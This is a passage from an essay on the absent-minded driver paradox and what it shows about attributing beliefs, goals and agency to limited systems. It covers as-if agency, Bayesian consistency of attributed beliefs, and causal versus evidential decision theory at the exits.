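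Dennett's main rule for ascribing beliefs gives the wrong result at the second exit. Under this rule, we credit a system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The driver has just passed an exit, which is highly relevant to him, so we would credit him with knowing that he is at the second. Dennett concedes that the rule ascribes somewhat too much, because people forget even important things. He also accepts that the stance gives no clear answer about some failures of rationality, such as self-deception, and that in those cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. But the story specifies exactly what the driver cannot remember, so an observer should be able to take his forgetting into account.

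### Policies and imagined environments

McGregor and colleagues belong to a research programme on "as-if" agency, whose researchers adopt Dennett's stance but take no position on what a true agent is. They ask only whether a system's effects on its surroundings are roughly what some formal theory of rationality would prescribe. If so, the system is an as-if agent relative to that theory.

They imagine a theorist who studies, for example, a robot that someone else designed for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist knows the robot's policy, which is how likely it is to take each action after any possible history of inputs and actions. Each time the robot acts and senses something, the theorist can work out a new policy that describes how the robot will behave from then on.

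The theorist then invents an environment for the robot. At each step, this environment takes in the robot's action and returns something for it to sense. On some steps it also produces a success signal, which the robot cannot sense. The theorist ascribes to the robot the goal of making success occur at least once, and further successes make no difference. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of environment a teleo-environment. It specifies both the beliefs and the goal ascribed to the robot, namely the world the robot supposedly takes itself to be in and what would count as success there.

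The theorist may attribute a teleo-environment to a policy if the policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy is more likely to succeed. The probability of success is the chance of succeeding on the present step plus the chance of succeeding only later.

The invented environment need not resemble the real one. Suppose a robot keeps pushing against a solid wall. Pushing would be optimal in an environment where the wall contains a hidden door that sometimes gives way, so the theorist may say that the robot falsely believes there is a door and wants to get through it.

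Many different attributions usually fit the same policy. McGregor and colleagues compare their framework with the classic theorems of decision theory, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which start from a person's preferences and derive numerical values for outcomes that are fixed except for simple changes, such as a change of scale. Someone interpreting a policy has less information, because inferring a person's preferences from her choices requires knowing her beliefs, and vice versa. Two attributions that fit the same behaviour may therefore have little in common.

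### Optimal for a limited mind

Most real systems do not behave optimally for any goal we would naturally ascribe to them. One way to allow for this is to subtract a penalty for thinking from the payoff. McGregor and colleagues instead compare the system only with a restricted set of policies, called a constrained class. A policy is optimal within the class if no other member has a higher probability of success. The class represents some limit on the system, such as how much it can remember or how often it can make a random choice.

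One family of classes limits the number of memory states. A system with two memory states can distinguish two situations, such as "I have not passed an exit" and "I have passed one", and behave differently in each. The driver's class contains systems with one memory state, which have no memory and so choose among their actions with the same probabilities at every step.

The method works only if the theorist has a good reason for choosing the class. If a class has only one member, that member is optimal for every environment, so a theorist who could choose the class freely could justify any attribution. In the story, the driver has no memory, which supplies a reason, but his behaviour alone would not reveal this. Someone who remembers every exit but ignores what he remembers could toss the same coin at each one. Such a person's policy would be a poor way to get home compared with everything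 else he could do. An observer therefore needs to know something about the driver's abilities, as well as his behaviour, to credit him with the goal of getting home.

### A road with endless exits

McGregor and colleagues alter the driver's road to suit their framework and simplify the analysis. The road has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver succeeds only if he turns off at the second. At each step he continues or exits, and he senses the same thing whatever he does.

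If he turns off at the first exit, he can never succeed. If he continues, he reaches the second exit, where turning off brings the success signal on the next step. Nothing he does after that matters. If he passes the second exit, he can no longer succeed, although he keeps meeting exits that look just like the first two.

Without memory, he has to use the same probability p of continuing at every exit. He succeeds by continuing once and then turning off, so his probability of success is

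p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

A memoryless driver's probability of success is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A driver with two memory states could succeed every time. A driver with neither memory nor a coin could only always exit or always continue. Both policies would always fail, so both would count as optimal among the policies available to him.

The best p is lower here than on Piccione and Rubinstein's road because this driver gets nothing if he goes too far, while theirs still gets a payoff of 1 for reaching the motel. To describe their road in terms of success, suppose that the driver is certain to succeed if he gets home and has probability 1/4 of succeeding if he reaches the motel, to match the payoffs of 4 and 1. His probability of success is then p(1 − p) + p²/4, which is a quarter of his original expected payoff, 4p − 3p², so the best p is still 2/3. The endless road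 makes the example simpler, but the argument does not depend on it.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that an observer may attribute the driver's problem to the policy p = 1/2, since it is optimal among memoryless policies. But they find that the attributed beliefs do not update consistently, because after he passes one exit, those beliefs place him at the second while his policy stays the same. They do not conclude from this that he is not an agent. Their rule for attribution concerns whether a policy is optimal for an environment from a given moment on. It does not cover whether the updated beliefs still fit at the next step, which can depend on the goal.

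The observer also cannot tell from the driver's behaviour that he wants to leave at the second exit. On a road where he had to turn off at the first junction and go straight on at the next, his probability of success would be (1 − p)p, and p = 1/2 would again be the only best memoryless policy. A driver who tosses a fair coin at every junction may therefore be trying to do either. The observer needs other evidence, such as what the driver said in the bar, to tell which.

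### A stricter definition of an agent

In an earlier paper, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) give a definition that does require beliefs to update consistently. They define an agent as a physical system together with a consistent interpretation of it as solving a problem. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard mathematical model of a problem in which someone chooses actions to earn rewards but cannot see the full state of the world.

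Biehl and Virgo's observer knows how the system works inside. Biehl and Virgo model the system as a machine with an internal state, which determines its output and changes with each input, sometimes by chance. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the hidden facts of an imagined world. When the machine moves to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must follow from the old belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The output in each state must also be the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

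In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation, this number is the probability that the imagined world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

Suppose the number is 0, so the machine takes action 1. In the imagined world, this makes the two conditions equally likely at the next step. The machine then receives an input that has probability 1/5 in condition 1 and 3/5 in condition 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of condition 1 is now 1/4. The machine's mechanism changes the number to 0.25, which matches the updated belief. The machine then takes action 2, which is the best action for that belief.

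The memoryless driver fails this test if the problem is to leave at the second exit. In Biehl and Virgo's machines the internal state fixes the output, so a coin toss has to be a random change of state. Suppose he has one state in which he continues and another in which he exits, and at each step he enters one of them at random. After he continues, either state may come next, so both must have the same updated belief. He therefore has only one belief throughout the drive. But continuing once rules out his being at the first exit, and continuing again rules out the second, so the only belief that can stay the same is that it is too late for his turns to matter. By this definition, he is not an agent with the goal of leaving at the second exit, even though no other memoryless policy is more likely to achieve that goal.

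Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one possible answer to the question of what an agent is. They chose its assumptions to make it precise, don't claim that those assumptions are realistic, and expect other assumptions to lead to other notions of agency. They do not argue that all agents are rational, or even that all agents have beliefs and goals. Their definition also requires exact updating by Bayes' rule, which would exclude a person who revises her beliefs sensibly but only approximately follows the rule. The driver does not meet the definition, so he lacks one clearly defined kind of agency, but he may have another.

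### The objection that agents need the right inner states

Many philosophers think that an observer's interpretation cannot make something an agent. On the standard theory of action, a person acts intentionally when her desires, beliefs and intentions cause her movements in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, most supporters of this theory are realists. They hold that we should ascribe these states to a system only if it has internal states with the right contents, however well ascribing them predicts what it does.

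The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an account of what these internal states must be like. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Part of the bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at the pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, this is how the state comes to represent red pellets, and the bird's pecking is an action because a thought with that content governs it.

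Thermostats do not meet Dretske's conditions, because their responses were designed rather than learned. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails, because its response evolved. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much, and Butlin grants that fully defending the requirement would take more argument.

Suppose the car whose p rises towards 2/3 in training also has a sensor that detects exits, and has learned to turn only when the sensor is active. It might then meet Dretske's conditions for turning off at an exit. On this account, it could act on the thought "here is an exit". But its internal states are the same at both exits, so it could not act on a thought about which one it had reached, or aim for the second by recognising it.

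Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, since a program that has learned to label pictures meets them without pursuing any goal. He adds that an agent must be able to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. The trained car seems to meet this condition. Continuing at the first exit earns no immediate reward, and training reinforces it because it can lead to home or the motel. A system can therefore learn the value of a later opportunity without being able to tell when the opportunity has arrived.

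Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists should also require some coherence in an agent's behaviour, because a system could have genuine inner representations of its goals and still act in ways that defeat them. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea summarises the argument with the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants her friends' respect. She has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or she will undo with one action what she gained by another. Accounts based on behaviour, such as Dennett's, already require some coherence, because they identify agents by a pattern of behaviour that makes sense as a whole. Shea also thinks that a system is more of an agent the more sophisticated its means of keeping its behaviour coherent.

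The driver has one set of preferences, so he has no competing goals to weigh, but his actions can still undermine each other. On a quarter of his drives on the endless road, he continues at the first exit, as he should, and then undoes the benefit by continuing at the second. Memory would prevent this. By Shea's standard, he therefore seems less of an agent than a driver who remembers, but not clearly a non-agent. His case also shows that an interpretation based on behaviour can be less coherent than Shea suggests, because an observer may attribute a goal to him at the start of the drive that his later behaviour does not fit.

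### The as-if reply

McGregor and colleagues allow that the realists may be right that thermostats lack something true agents have, but think it is still worth explaining in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. An engineer can explain a robot's movements by its gears while an observer explains them by a goal, and both can be right. Attributing a belief to a system in this sense means claiming that the system behaves consistently with the belief, not that it reasons about it. A person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having considered that the square of this number is 49. The framework cannot distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits from the belief that the number of biscuits squared is 49, because both describe the same state of the world.

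This reply avoids the dispute but loses part of what made the intentional stance useful. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not identify which of the permitted attributions are more natural or helpful, which Dennett's test of predictive success was meant to do.

Dennett's bolder reply is that the stance itself constrains what is inside the system. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it makes its "beliefs" concern heat. If engineers gave it eyes to notice shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would need a much more complicated interior, and fewer and fewer other jobs would suit it. Eventually only one interpretation would be practical, and Dennett would then say that it has beliefs about the heat in the room it controls.

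The driver on the endless road is at the simple end of this scale. His fair coin would work equally well on the road where he has to turn off first and then go straight on, just as the thermostat's mechanism would work in a water tank. If we consider only what he does at the exits, little ties his behaviour to one goal.

The man in Piccione and Rubinstein's story has much more going on inside him. He knows the road, the payoffs and the limits of his memory, and he chooses his policy because of what he knows. A realist can therefore accept that he is an agent in the bar. At the exits he still has these beliefs, but he has no belief about his position that changes as he drives. Looking inside him confirms this, but realists, like observers who rely on behaviour, still have to decide whether an agent's beliefs must change as it progresses towards its goal.

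## Must an agent's beliefs update over time?

A driver with an ordinary memory passes the first exit, concludes that the next one is the second, and turns off there. An observer who interprets this driver as wanting to get home can keep that interpretation for the whole journey by revising the beliefs she ascribes to the driver. McGregor and colleagues work out when an observer can do this for systems in general. She always can if the system's policy is the best of all possible policies for the ascribed goal, but sometimes cannot if it is only the best that a limited system can manage. The absent-minded driver is one of their examples of the second case.

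### Updating on not having succeeded

An observer who knows what a system has just done and sensed can use Bayes' rule to revise the beliefs ascribed to it. McGregor and colleagues add to this evidence the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering. Engineers use "filtering" to mean repeatedly updating an estimate of something that changes, and this kind is value-laden because the ascribed goal affects how the ascribed beliefs change.

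The extra assumption follows from defining a goal as succeeding at least once. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but cannot sense whether it has. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B can bring a first success if it failed. Under ordinary updating, A has a 90% chance of bringing a success. But a second success adds nothing, so the system should ignore that possibility and take B. For the updated beliefs to explain this choice, an observer has to leave out the cases in which the system has already succeeded.

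She can also keep to ordinary updating if she ascribes slightly different beliefs at the start. In the altered version, no further success is possible after the first. Every policy still has the same chance of at least one success, but A can no longer achieve anything, so ordinary updating now favours B as well.

This subtlety does not cause the driver's trouble. On the road with endless exits, a driver who has only just passed the first exit cannot have succeeded yet, so assuming that he has not succeeded adds no information.

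### When the best policy stays the best

Filtering gives the observer an updated problem, but the rest of the system's behaviour may not solve it well. According to the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy that is best from the start remains best from any later point. McGregor and colleagues ask when this holds for a system that is optimal only within a constrained class, such as policies that need no memory. After a given history, they compare the system with every policy in the class that could have produced that history.

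McGregor and colleagues' answer depends on an operation called splicing, which joins two policies at a particular history of actions and observations. The system follows the first policy unless and until that exact history occurs. From then on, it behaves as the second policy would have after the same history. A class of policies is closed under splicing if splicing any two of its members always produces another member. They prove that in any such class, the best policy for a problem remains the best for the updated problem.

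The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a policy is the best in its class, and that with probability r it goes through a certain history without succeeding. Its overall chance of success is

(chance of succeeding in any other way) + r × (chance of succeeding after that history).

Suppose another permitted policy would do better after this history, by an amount d. If we splice that policy in, the first term stays the same, because the spliced policy differs from the original only after this history, and the second term rises by rd. The spliced policy is also in the class, so it would beat the policy we assumed was best, which is a contradiction. McGregor and colleagues prove the result for histories of one step and then extend it one step at a time.

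The class of all policies is closed under splicing, and so is the class of policies that never randomize, because splicing two of them introduces no randomness. The class of policies that may toss a coin only once is not closed, since a policy that has used its toss cannot switch to one that still has a toss to come. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the best policy in this class still stays the best. For every problem, some policy without randomness does at least as well as any other, so a second toss is never needed. Closure under splicing is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary. The memoryless policies are not closed either, but that alone does not show that the driver fails.

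### The driver after one exit

On the endless road, the driver wants to leave at the second exit. His best memoryless policy is to continue past each exit with probability p = 1/2. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to turn off at the next one. A driver who continues with probability p turns off there with probability 1 − p.

| Probability p of continuing | Chance of success from the start | Chance of success after one "continue" |
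|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The fair coin, which was the best policy at the start, now succeeds only half the time, while policies close to "always exit" are almost certain to succeed. "Always exit" itself is excluded, since a driver who follows it never gets past the first exit. So no memoryless policy is best for the updated problem; whatever p the driver chooses, a slightly lower one would be better.

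The same thing happens in Piccione and Rubinstein's example. After passing the first exit, a driver with p = 2/3 has an expected payoff of 4 − 3(2/3) = 2, while one with p = 1/100 would have an expected payoff of 3.97.

Splicing would help the driver if he could do it. Suppose that on the endless road he tossed a fair coin at the first exit and, if he continued, switched to p = 1/100. He would succeed with probability 1/2 × 99/100 = 0.495, almost twice as often as with his best memoryless policy. But he would need a second memory state to behave differently after continuing than before.

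One might object that the comparison is unfair, because a driver with p = 1/100 reaches the second exit on only one drive in a hundred. We would hardly advise anyone to adopt his policy. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a similar difficulty in problems where a policy must also respect some limit. The best policy from the start may not be the best for someone who starts at a later point, and one researcher had lamented that this violates Bellman's principle. The paper responds by questioning whether the rest of the policy must be optimal for the same problem, since arriving at a place is different from starting there.

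The driver's coin remains optimal for one problem, choosing a single p for a whole drive that begins at the first exit. An observer may still ascribe that problem to him at the second exit. But then she is no longer updating anything and is describing the choice he made in the bar, as on the policy view.

### The same failure with more memory

McGregor and colleagues construct another example to show that such failures are not confined to systems that, like the driver, have no memory or need to randomize. A machine with n memory states sees one of n signals at each step. It has n + 1 possible actions, one for copying each signal and one special action. It must begin with the special action and then always copy the signal it saw last. While it does so, it has some chance of success at every step, but a mistake soon ends its chances for good.

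The machine's memory state determines how likely it is to take each action. With n states it can copy all n signals perfectly, but then it has no state left for the special action. The best policy takes the special action reliably at the start and gives up copying one of the signals. After the first step, the special action has no further use. Another machine could copy every signal almost perfectly but have a tiny probability of taking the special action in one of its states. It would rarely get past the first step, but if it did, it would almost certainly succeed. The policy that was best at the start would still have a substantial chance of failing whenever the signal it gave up copying appeared.

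The best policy in this example does not randomize, but the policy that overtakes it does. In a simpler case, neither policy randomizes. Suppose a machine with two memory states has to press a start button, and then press a red button if a red light comes on or a green button if a green light does. The red light comes on 60% of the time. With only two states, the machine cannot assign one to each of the three buttons, so it does best to press start and then red, whatever it sees. If the green light comes on, it still presses red and fails, while a two-state machine that presses start and then green would be certain to succeed at that point.

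The distinction between having no memory and having a little is also not a sharp one. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that a policy with finite memory can be modelled as a memoryless one by treating the memory as part of the surroundings. For example, a driver who keeps a note on the dashboard can be treated as a memoryless driver whose surroundings include the note. More memory would fix the driver's failure on his own road, but a machine with any fixed amount of memory will fail in the same way on some other task.

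### Why updating does not give three-fifths

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver believes the same thing at every exit: that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. An observer might hope to use this as the only belief of a driver with a single internal state.

Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent does not allow this. They require the new belief in a situation to equal the probability of being in that situation and receiving the actual input, divided by the total probability of that input. The observer calculates both probabilities from the old belief and the action just taken.

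Suppose the driver continues and then sees an exit. If he was at the first exit, which had probability 3/5, he is now at the second and sees it. If he was at the second, which had probability 2/5, he has gone on to the motel and sees no exit. The probability of seeing an exit is therefore 3/5, so his new belief that he is at the second exit should be (3/5)/(3/5) = 1, and his belief that he is at the first should be 0. But his internal state has not changed, so it still stands for a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second.

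A different starting belief would not help. If he gives the first exit any nonzero probability, continuing and seeing another exit should make him certain that he is at the second. If he starts out certain that he is at the second, his belief passes this step only because he considers seeing another exit impossible, and Biehl and Virgo place no condition on inputs that the interpretation treats as impossible. But a driver with that belief should always turn off, and this one continues with probability 2/3.

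A driver with no memory is still correct to hold the belief of 3/5 about where he is. He calculates it from how often he visits each exit, without revising an earlier belief. To reach it by updating, he would have to become certain that he was at the second exit and then forget this, but Bayes' rule has no step for forgetting evidence.

### Is there really no consistent interpretation?

Strictly speaking, the driver's policy does have a consistent interpretation, because an observer can always suppose that the driver believes success is impossible whatever he does. Every policy is then optimal, since all have zero chance of success. Nothing he does or senses would change this belief, so it stays the same at every update. This interpretation is consistent, but it explains nothing. McGregor and colleagues call the imagined world in it the doom environment.

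McGregor and colleagues' two papers differ on how much the driver's case shows. In the overview for cognitive scientists, they write that no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits the driver's policy. Doom is a counterexample, and they grant in that paper's abstract that every system has at least a trivial interpretation. In the technical companion, they claim only that the beliefs fail to update consistently if the observer attributes the absent-minded driver's problem to him. The calculation supports this narrower claim about the driver's own goal.

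The theorem implies that the fair coin also has a nontrivial consistent attribution, though neither paper addresses this. The class of all policies is closed under splicing, so any attribution under which the coin is the best of all policies will keep fitting as it updates. To show that a nontrivial one exists, it is therefore enough to find a goal that the coin is certain to achieve and some other policies are not.

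Suppose the observer imagines a world in which only one of the two actions, continuing or exiting, can lead to success. The driver does not know which, and thinks both equally likely. Each time he takes the right action, he has an even chance of succeeding, and he can keep trying forever. If he tosses a coin every time, he will take the right action again and again, so he is certain to succeed eventually. If he always continues or always exits, he succeeds only if he picked the right action, which has probability 1/2.

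His supposed beliefs now change in an ordinary way. After he has continued once without success, the probability that continuing is the right action falls from 1/2 to 1/3. He keeps tossing the same coin, and doing so is still certain to succeed. A policy can therefore stay the same while beliefs change, as long as the changes never call for different behaviour. The driver's own goal, however, requires him to continue at one exit and turn off at the next.

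This attribution does not explain why the driver uses 1/2, because any p strictly between 0 and 1 would achieve the imagined goal for certain. That goal also has nothing to do with leaving a road at the second exit. Someone who knows what the driver planned in the bar has no reason to adopt this attribution.

### Good regulators

A related theorem, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), gives conditions under which an observer can always find beliefs that update. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits, has to be a model of that system. Researchers on artificial life have since built many devices that perform tasks without any apparent model of their surroundings. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues reconcile these devices with Conant and Ashby's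 idea by treating the model as something an observer ascribes.

In their framework, the observer first decides which combinations of the system's state and the state of its surroundings count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The system is a good regulator if there is some collection of good combinations that it never leaves once inside. The observer then uses this collection to assign beliefs. When the system is in a given internal state, she credits it with believing that its surroundings are in one of the states that occur with that internal state in the collection. Since the system never leaves the collection, its next belief will always allow for what actually happens next. It will therefore always believe, correctly, that its goal is being met.

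Beliefs of this kind are lists of possibilities without probabilities. Virgo and colleagues also allow the system to forget. After taking in new evidence, it may adopt a longer list than the evidence requires, as long as it leaves out nothing that is still possible.

The theorem does not cover the driver who tosses a coin, because it applies only to systems that involve no chance. Virgo and colleagues describe the extension to chance as "not obvious". The theorem is also about systems that always succeed, and the best plan gets the driver home on only two drives out of nine. It does cover a driver who always continues, if his goal is just to stay out of the disastrous area. His single internal state then stands for the belief that he is at one of the two exits or at the motel, which remains true all night. Virgo and colleagues say that a doorstop can likewise have a single unchanging belief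 about a complicated world, but they doubt that anyone should take this interpretation seriously.

If a system is allowed to forget, the absent-minded driver's unchanging belief is consistent, although it is inconsistent under Biehl and Virgo's rule. Suppose his belief is a list of the exits he might be at, the first and the second. When he continues and sees another exit, the evidence leaves only the second, but he may forget this and add the first back, so his belief is the same as before. The list cannot explain why he continues with probability 2/3, however, because it does not include how likely he is to be at each exit.

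### Should an observer insist on consistency?

Without some requirement of consistency, an observer could credit a system with one set of beliefs and goals now and an unrelated set at the next step. Since every policy is optimal for some set of beliefs and goals, no behaviour could ever prove her wrong. A consistent attribution commits her to a prediction. If she assumes that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver wants to get home and updates his beliefs after the first exit, she predicts that he will turn off at the second. He does so only one time in three, which shows that he does not respond to his own progress.

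The case for dropping the requirement comes mainly from philosophers who deny that a rational person's beliefs must fit with her earlier beliefs. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden considers an apparent counterexample. A physicist called Frank changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. He seems irrational, yet nobody minds if different physicists at a conference hold all the views that he goes through. Hedden thinks that evidence explains the difference, rather than a duty to agree with one's past self that one doesn't have towards other people. The physicists presumably have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day and so should have the same beliefs.

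Hedden also argues from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. If the rule is that a person must update her own earlier beliefs, we cannot apply it to the copies until we settle that question. But it seems clear what each copy should believe, because we know what evidence each has. Hedden would therefore replace the rule with one about what to believe given one's present evidence.

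The driver's beliefs meet this standard. He has the same evidence at both exits, so he should have the same beliefs at both. Frank's mistake is to change his beliefs when his evidence has not changed. An observer who expects the driver to become certain that he is at the second exit is asking him to make the same mistake.

Hedden expects people who follow such rules to end up, as a by-product, with beliefs that are generally coherent over time. This is plausible for most people, because they remember most of what they learn and their evidence accumulates. But the driver can follow the rules perfectly without his beliefs becoming coherent over time. He can believe what his evidence supports and still lose track of how far he has gone, although believing what one's evidence supports and keeping track of one's progress usually go together.

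In the blog post *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni extends Hedden's view from beliefs to decisions. On this view, a person's earlier and later selves are different deciders, and the later self has no duty to complete a series of actions that the earlier one began. The resulting series may be worse than another that was available, but neither self could choose the whole series. An intention binds the later self only if it leaves her nothing to decide. One objection is that people could then never act on their intentions, since some time always passes between intending and acting. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between, so the later self has no reason to act differently.

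That reply fits the driver unusually well. DiGiovanni's selves conflict when the later one knows something the earlier one did not. The driver knows nothing at the second exit that he did not know at the first, so his selves at the two exits have nothing to disagree about.

These arguments concern what a person may reasonably believe and do, whereas the observer wants to know which descriptions fit a system over a period of time. Someone can owe nothing to her past self and still be hard to describe as pursuing a goal, if she acts without regard to what she has already achieved. So Hedden's argument shows that the driver is not irrational, but it does not show that the observer's interpretation fits him.

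But a strict requirement would exclude too much. McGregor and colleagues' signal-copying machine can have any number of memory states from two up, so for each number there is a task at which the best available policy fails to update consistently. People and computers all have limited memory, so there might be no agents at all if an agent had to pass the test for every goal for which its policy was the best it could manage. Applying the test to one goal at a time is more reasonable. The driver with a memory then passes it for the goal of getting home, and the absent-minded driver fails it.

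An observer could also adopt a weaker requirement, that a system's beliefs fit whatever it can retain. She would update the driver's belief after each turn and then let him forget, which returns it to 3/5 whenever he is at an exit. Unlike a list of possibilities, this belief has probabilities, so she can check whether it fits what he does. It fits if he is choosing only his present turn, because exiting and continuing are then equally good and p = 2/3 is among his best choices. If he is choosing all his later turns as well, p = 1/3 is best given the same belief, so the interpretation already fails at the first exit.

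## Does the driver control one turn or every turn?

The driver's belief about where he is depends on the p he uses and on whether he follows thirding or halfing. Fixing that belief at 3/5 changes how controlling one turn compares with controlling every turn, so a fair comparison has to let the belief vary with p and try both rules.

Causal decision theory gives him control of one turn, and evidential decision theory in effect gives him every turn.

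### Four ways to reason at an exit

On the standard payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, two of the four pairings recover the best plan and two miss it.

| Decision theory | Rule for belief | p chosen | Value as judged at an exit | Average payoff per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.600 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.670 | 1.275 |
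| Causal | Halfing | 0.743 | 1.485 | 1.316 |

An evidential thirder who considers using p at every exit believes with probability 1/(1 + p) that he is at the first, where his prospects are 4p − 3p². With probability p/(1 + p) he is at the second, where they are 4 − 3p. The value of p is therefore

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The slope is zero where 3p² + 6p = 4, which gives p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. Milano and Perea's way of updating led to the same figure. Schwarz finds this formula in the appendix to Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver*.

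The numerator is twice the planning-stage payoff, because every drive that earns anything visits both exits and the driver counts the payoff at each. The denominator is the average number of exits he visits per drive. So he maximizes his payoff per exit visited rather than per drive, and gives up some payoff to visit fewer exits.

A causal halfer takes the probability q of continuing at the other exit as given, and believes with probability 1 − q/2 that he is at the first exit. His gain from continuing rather than turning off is

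(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − (q/2) × 3 = 4 − 13q/2 + 3q²/2,

which is zero at q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. He continues too often because he underestimates his chance of being at the second exit. A driver who uses 2/3 makes two-fifths of his visits there, but a halfer puts the chance at only one-third.

The two successful pairings avoid double counting in different ways. Causal thirding credits each visit with a single turn, while evidential halfing divides each drive's weight among its visits. Tewolde and colleagues base their two kinds of equilibrium on these pairings in their 2023 paper on computational complexity.

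### Schwarz's different result for the causal halfer

The figure of 0.743 assumes that if the driver is at the first exit, his coin sends him onward with its ordinary probability. Schwarz's halfer uses the lower probability p/(2 − p) there, so the value of using p now, when he expects to use q, becomes

[p/(2 − p)] × (1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + (q/2)(4 − 3p).

The tipping point is still 0.743. At that probability, turning off for certain and continuing for certain are each worth 1.485, but the coin that continues with probability 0.743 is worth only 1.316, so the driver would rather not toss it. The blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* shows, with simpler payoffs, that one of the two certain choices always looks best, whatever coin he expects to use. Choosing it then makes the other look better, so a causal halfer has no stable policy on Schwarz's formulation.

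Schwarz also considers solving this by requiring q to equal p. The expected probability q covers any exit the driver reaches, including the present one, so it makes little sense to hold q fixed while choosing p. With q equal to p, the formula reduces to 4p − 3p² and the causal halfer chooses 2/3. But this gives him control of every turn, which causal decision theory seemed to deny him. Schwarz leaves open whether one could instead treat the present exit separately from the other.

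### A road where the two successful pairings part

On the original road, a driver who continues with probability p = 2/3 could control one turn or both. Wei Dai's payoffs, 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, distinguish these cases. A driver who continues with probability p at both turns gets an average payoff of 1 − p + 2p². For a causal thirder who expects to continue with probability q at the other turn, the gain from continuing at this one is (4q − 1)/(1 + q).

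| Probability of continuing | Gain from continuing this once | Passes the one-turn test? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | Yes | 7/8 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | No | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | Yes | 2 |

Three policies pass the one-turn test, including p = 1/4, the worst policy available on this road. It passes because the driver is indifferent between his two turns, just as he is at the best plan on the original road. An evidential halfer maximizes the average payoff itself, so he always continues. His payoff can exceed that of a policy that passes the one-turn test by any amount. If the motel were worth 200, "always exit" would still pass with a payoff of 1.

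In a 2024 working paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study when, in general, choices made on the spot agree with the best plan. Berker and colleagues report one result from the paper, that every best plan is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. In an evidential equilibrium, the decider cannot gain by changing the rule at one information set while keeping the others fixed. The driver has only one information set, so this condition covers his whole policy, and only a best plan satisfies it.

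Whether a decider controls one turn or every turn at an information set matters only if he can come back to it. If no path crosses an information set twice, evidential and causal equilibria are the same, so neither theory helps the woman whose key rusts in the flowerpot.

### Irrational, or uncoordinated with himself?

A driver who always turns off on Wei Dai's road can justify any single turn, given what he expects to do at the other exit. Two people who each controlled one exit and couldn't communicate might reason the same way, and we would call them badly coordinated rather than irrational.

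Comparing the driver to two strangers excuses him too easily. Strangers can't be sure they will change their minds together, but he knows that an argument that convinces him at this exit would also convince him at the other. He also had time to think in the bar, where Aumann and colleagues allow him to coordinate his turns, and if he had done so he would have decided to continue. If he gets stuck after planning, his mistake is in the plan, even though each turn is right given the other.

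The excuse is better for a decider that never plans and improves only by small steps. Starting from "always exit", p has to rise above 1/2 before the average payoff exceeds 1, and every small step lowers the average payoff. If a training process starts a car at a random p between 0 and 1 and then follows the slope of the payoff, p will start below 1/4 about a quarter of the time, and the car will then end at "always exit". Such a car fails to coordinate its turns, but it hasn't ignored a comparison it could make.

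Memory alone would not guarantee that the driver escapes a bad plan. If he could tell the exits apart and planned to turn off at both, turning off at the first would still be right given his plan for the second, and he would never reach the second and discover that his plan there was bad. Reasoning backwards from the second exit would correct this. Berker and colleagues find single-player problems in which gaining perfect recall lowers the payoff under some definitions of equilibrium. They call this a pathology because the player could always ignore what she remembers.

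### Bets that guarantee a loss

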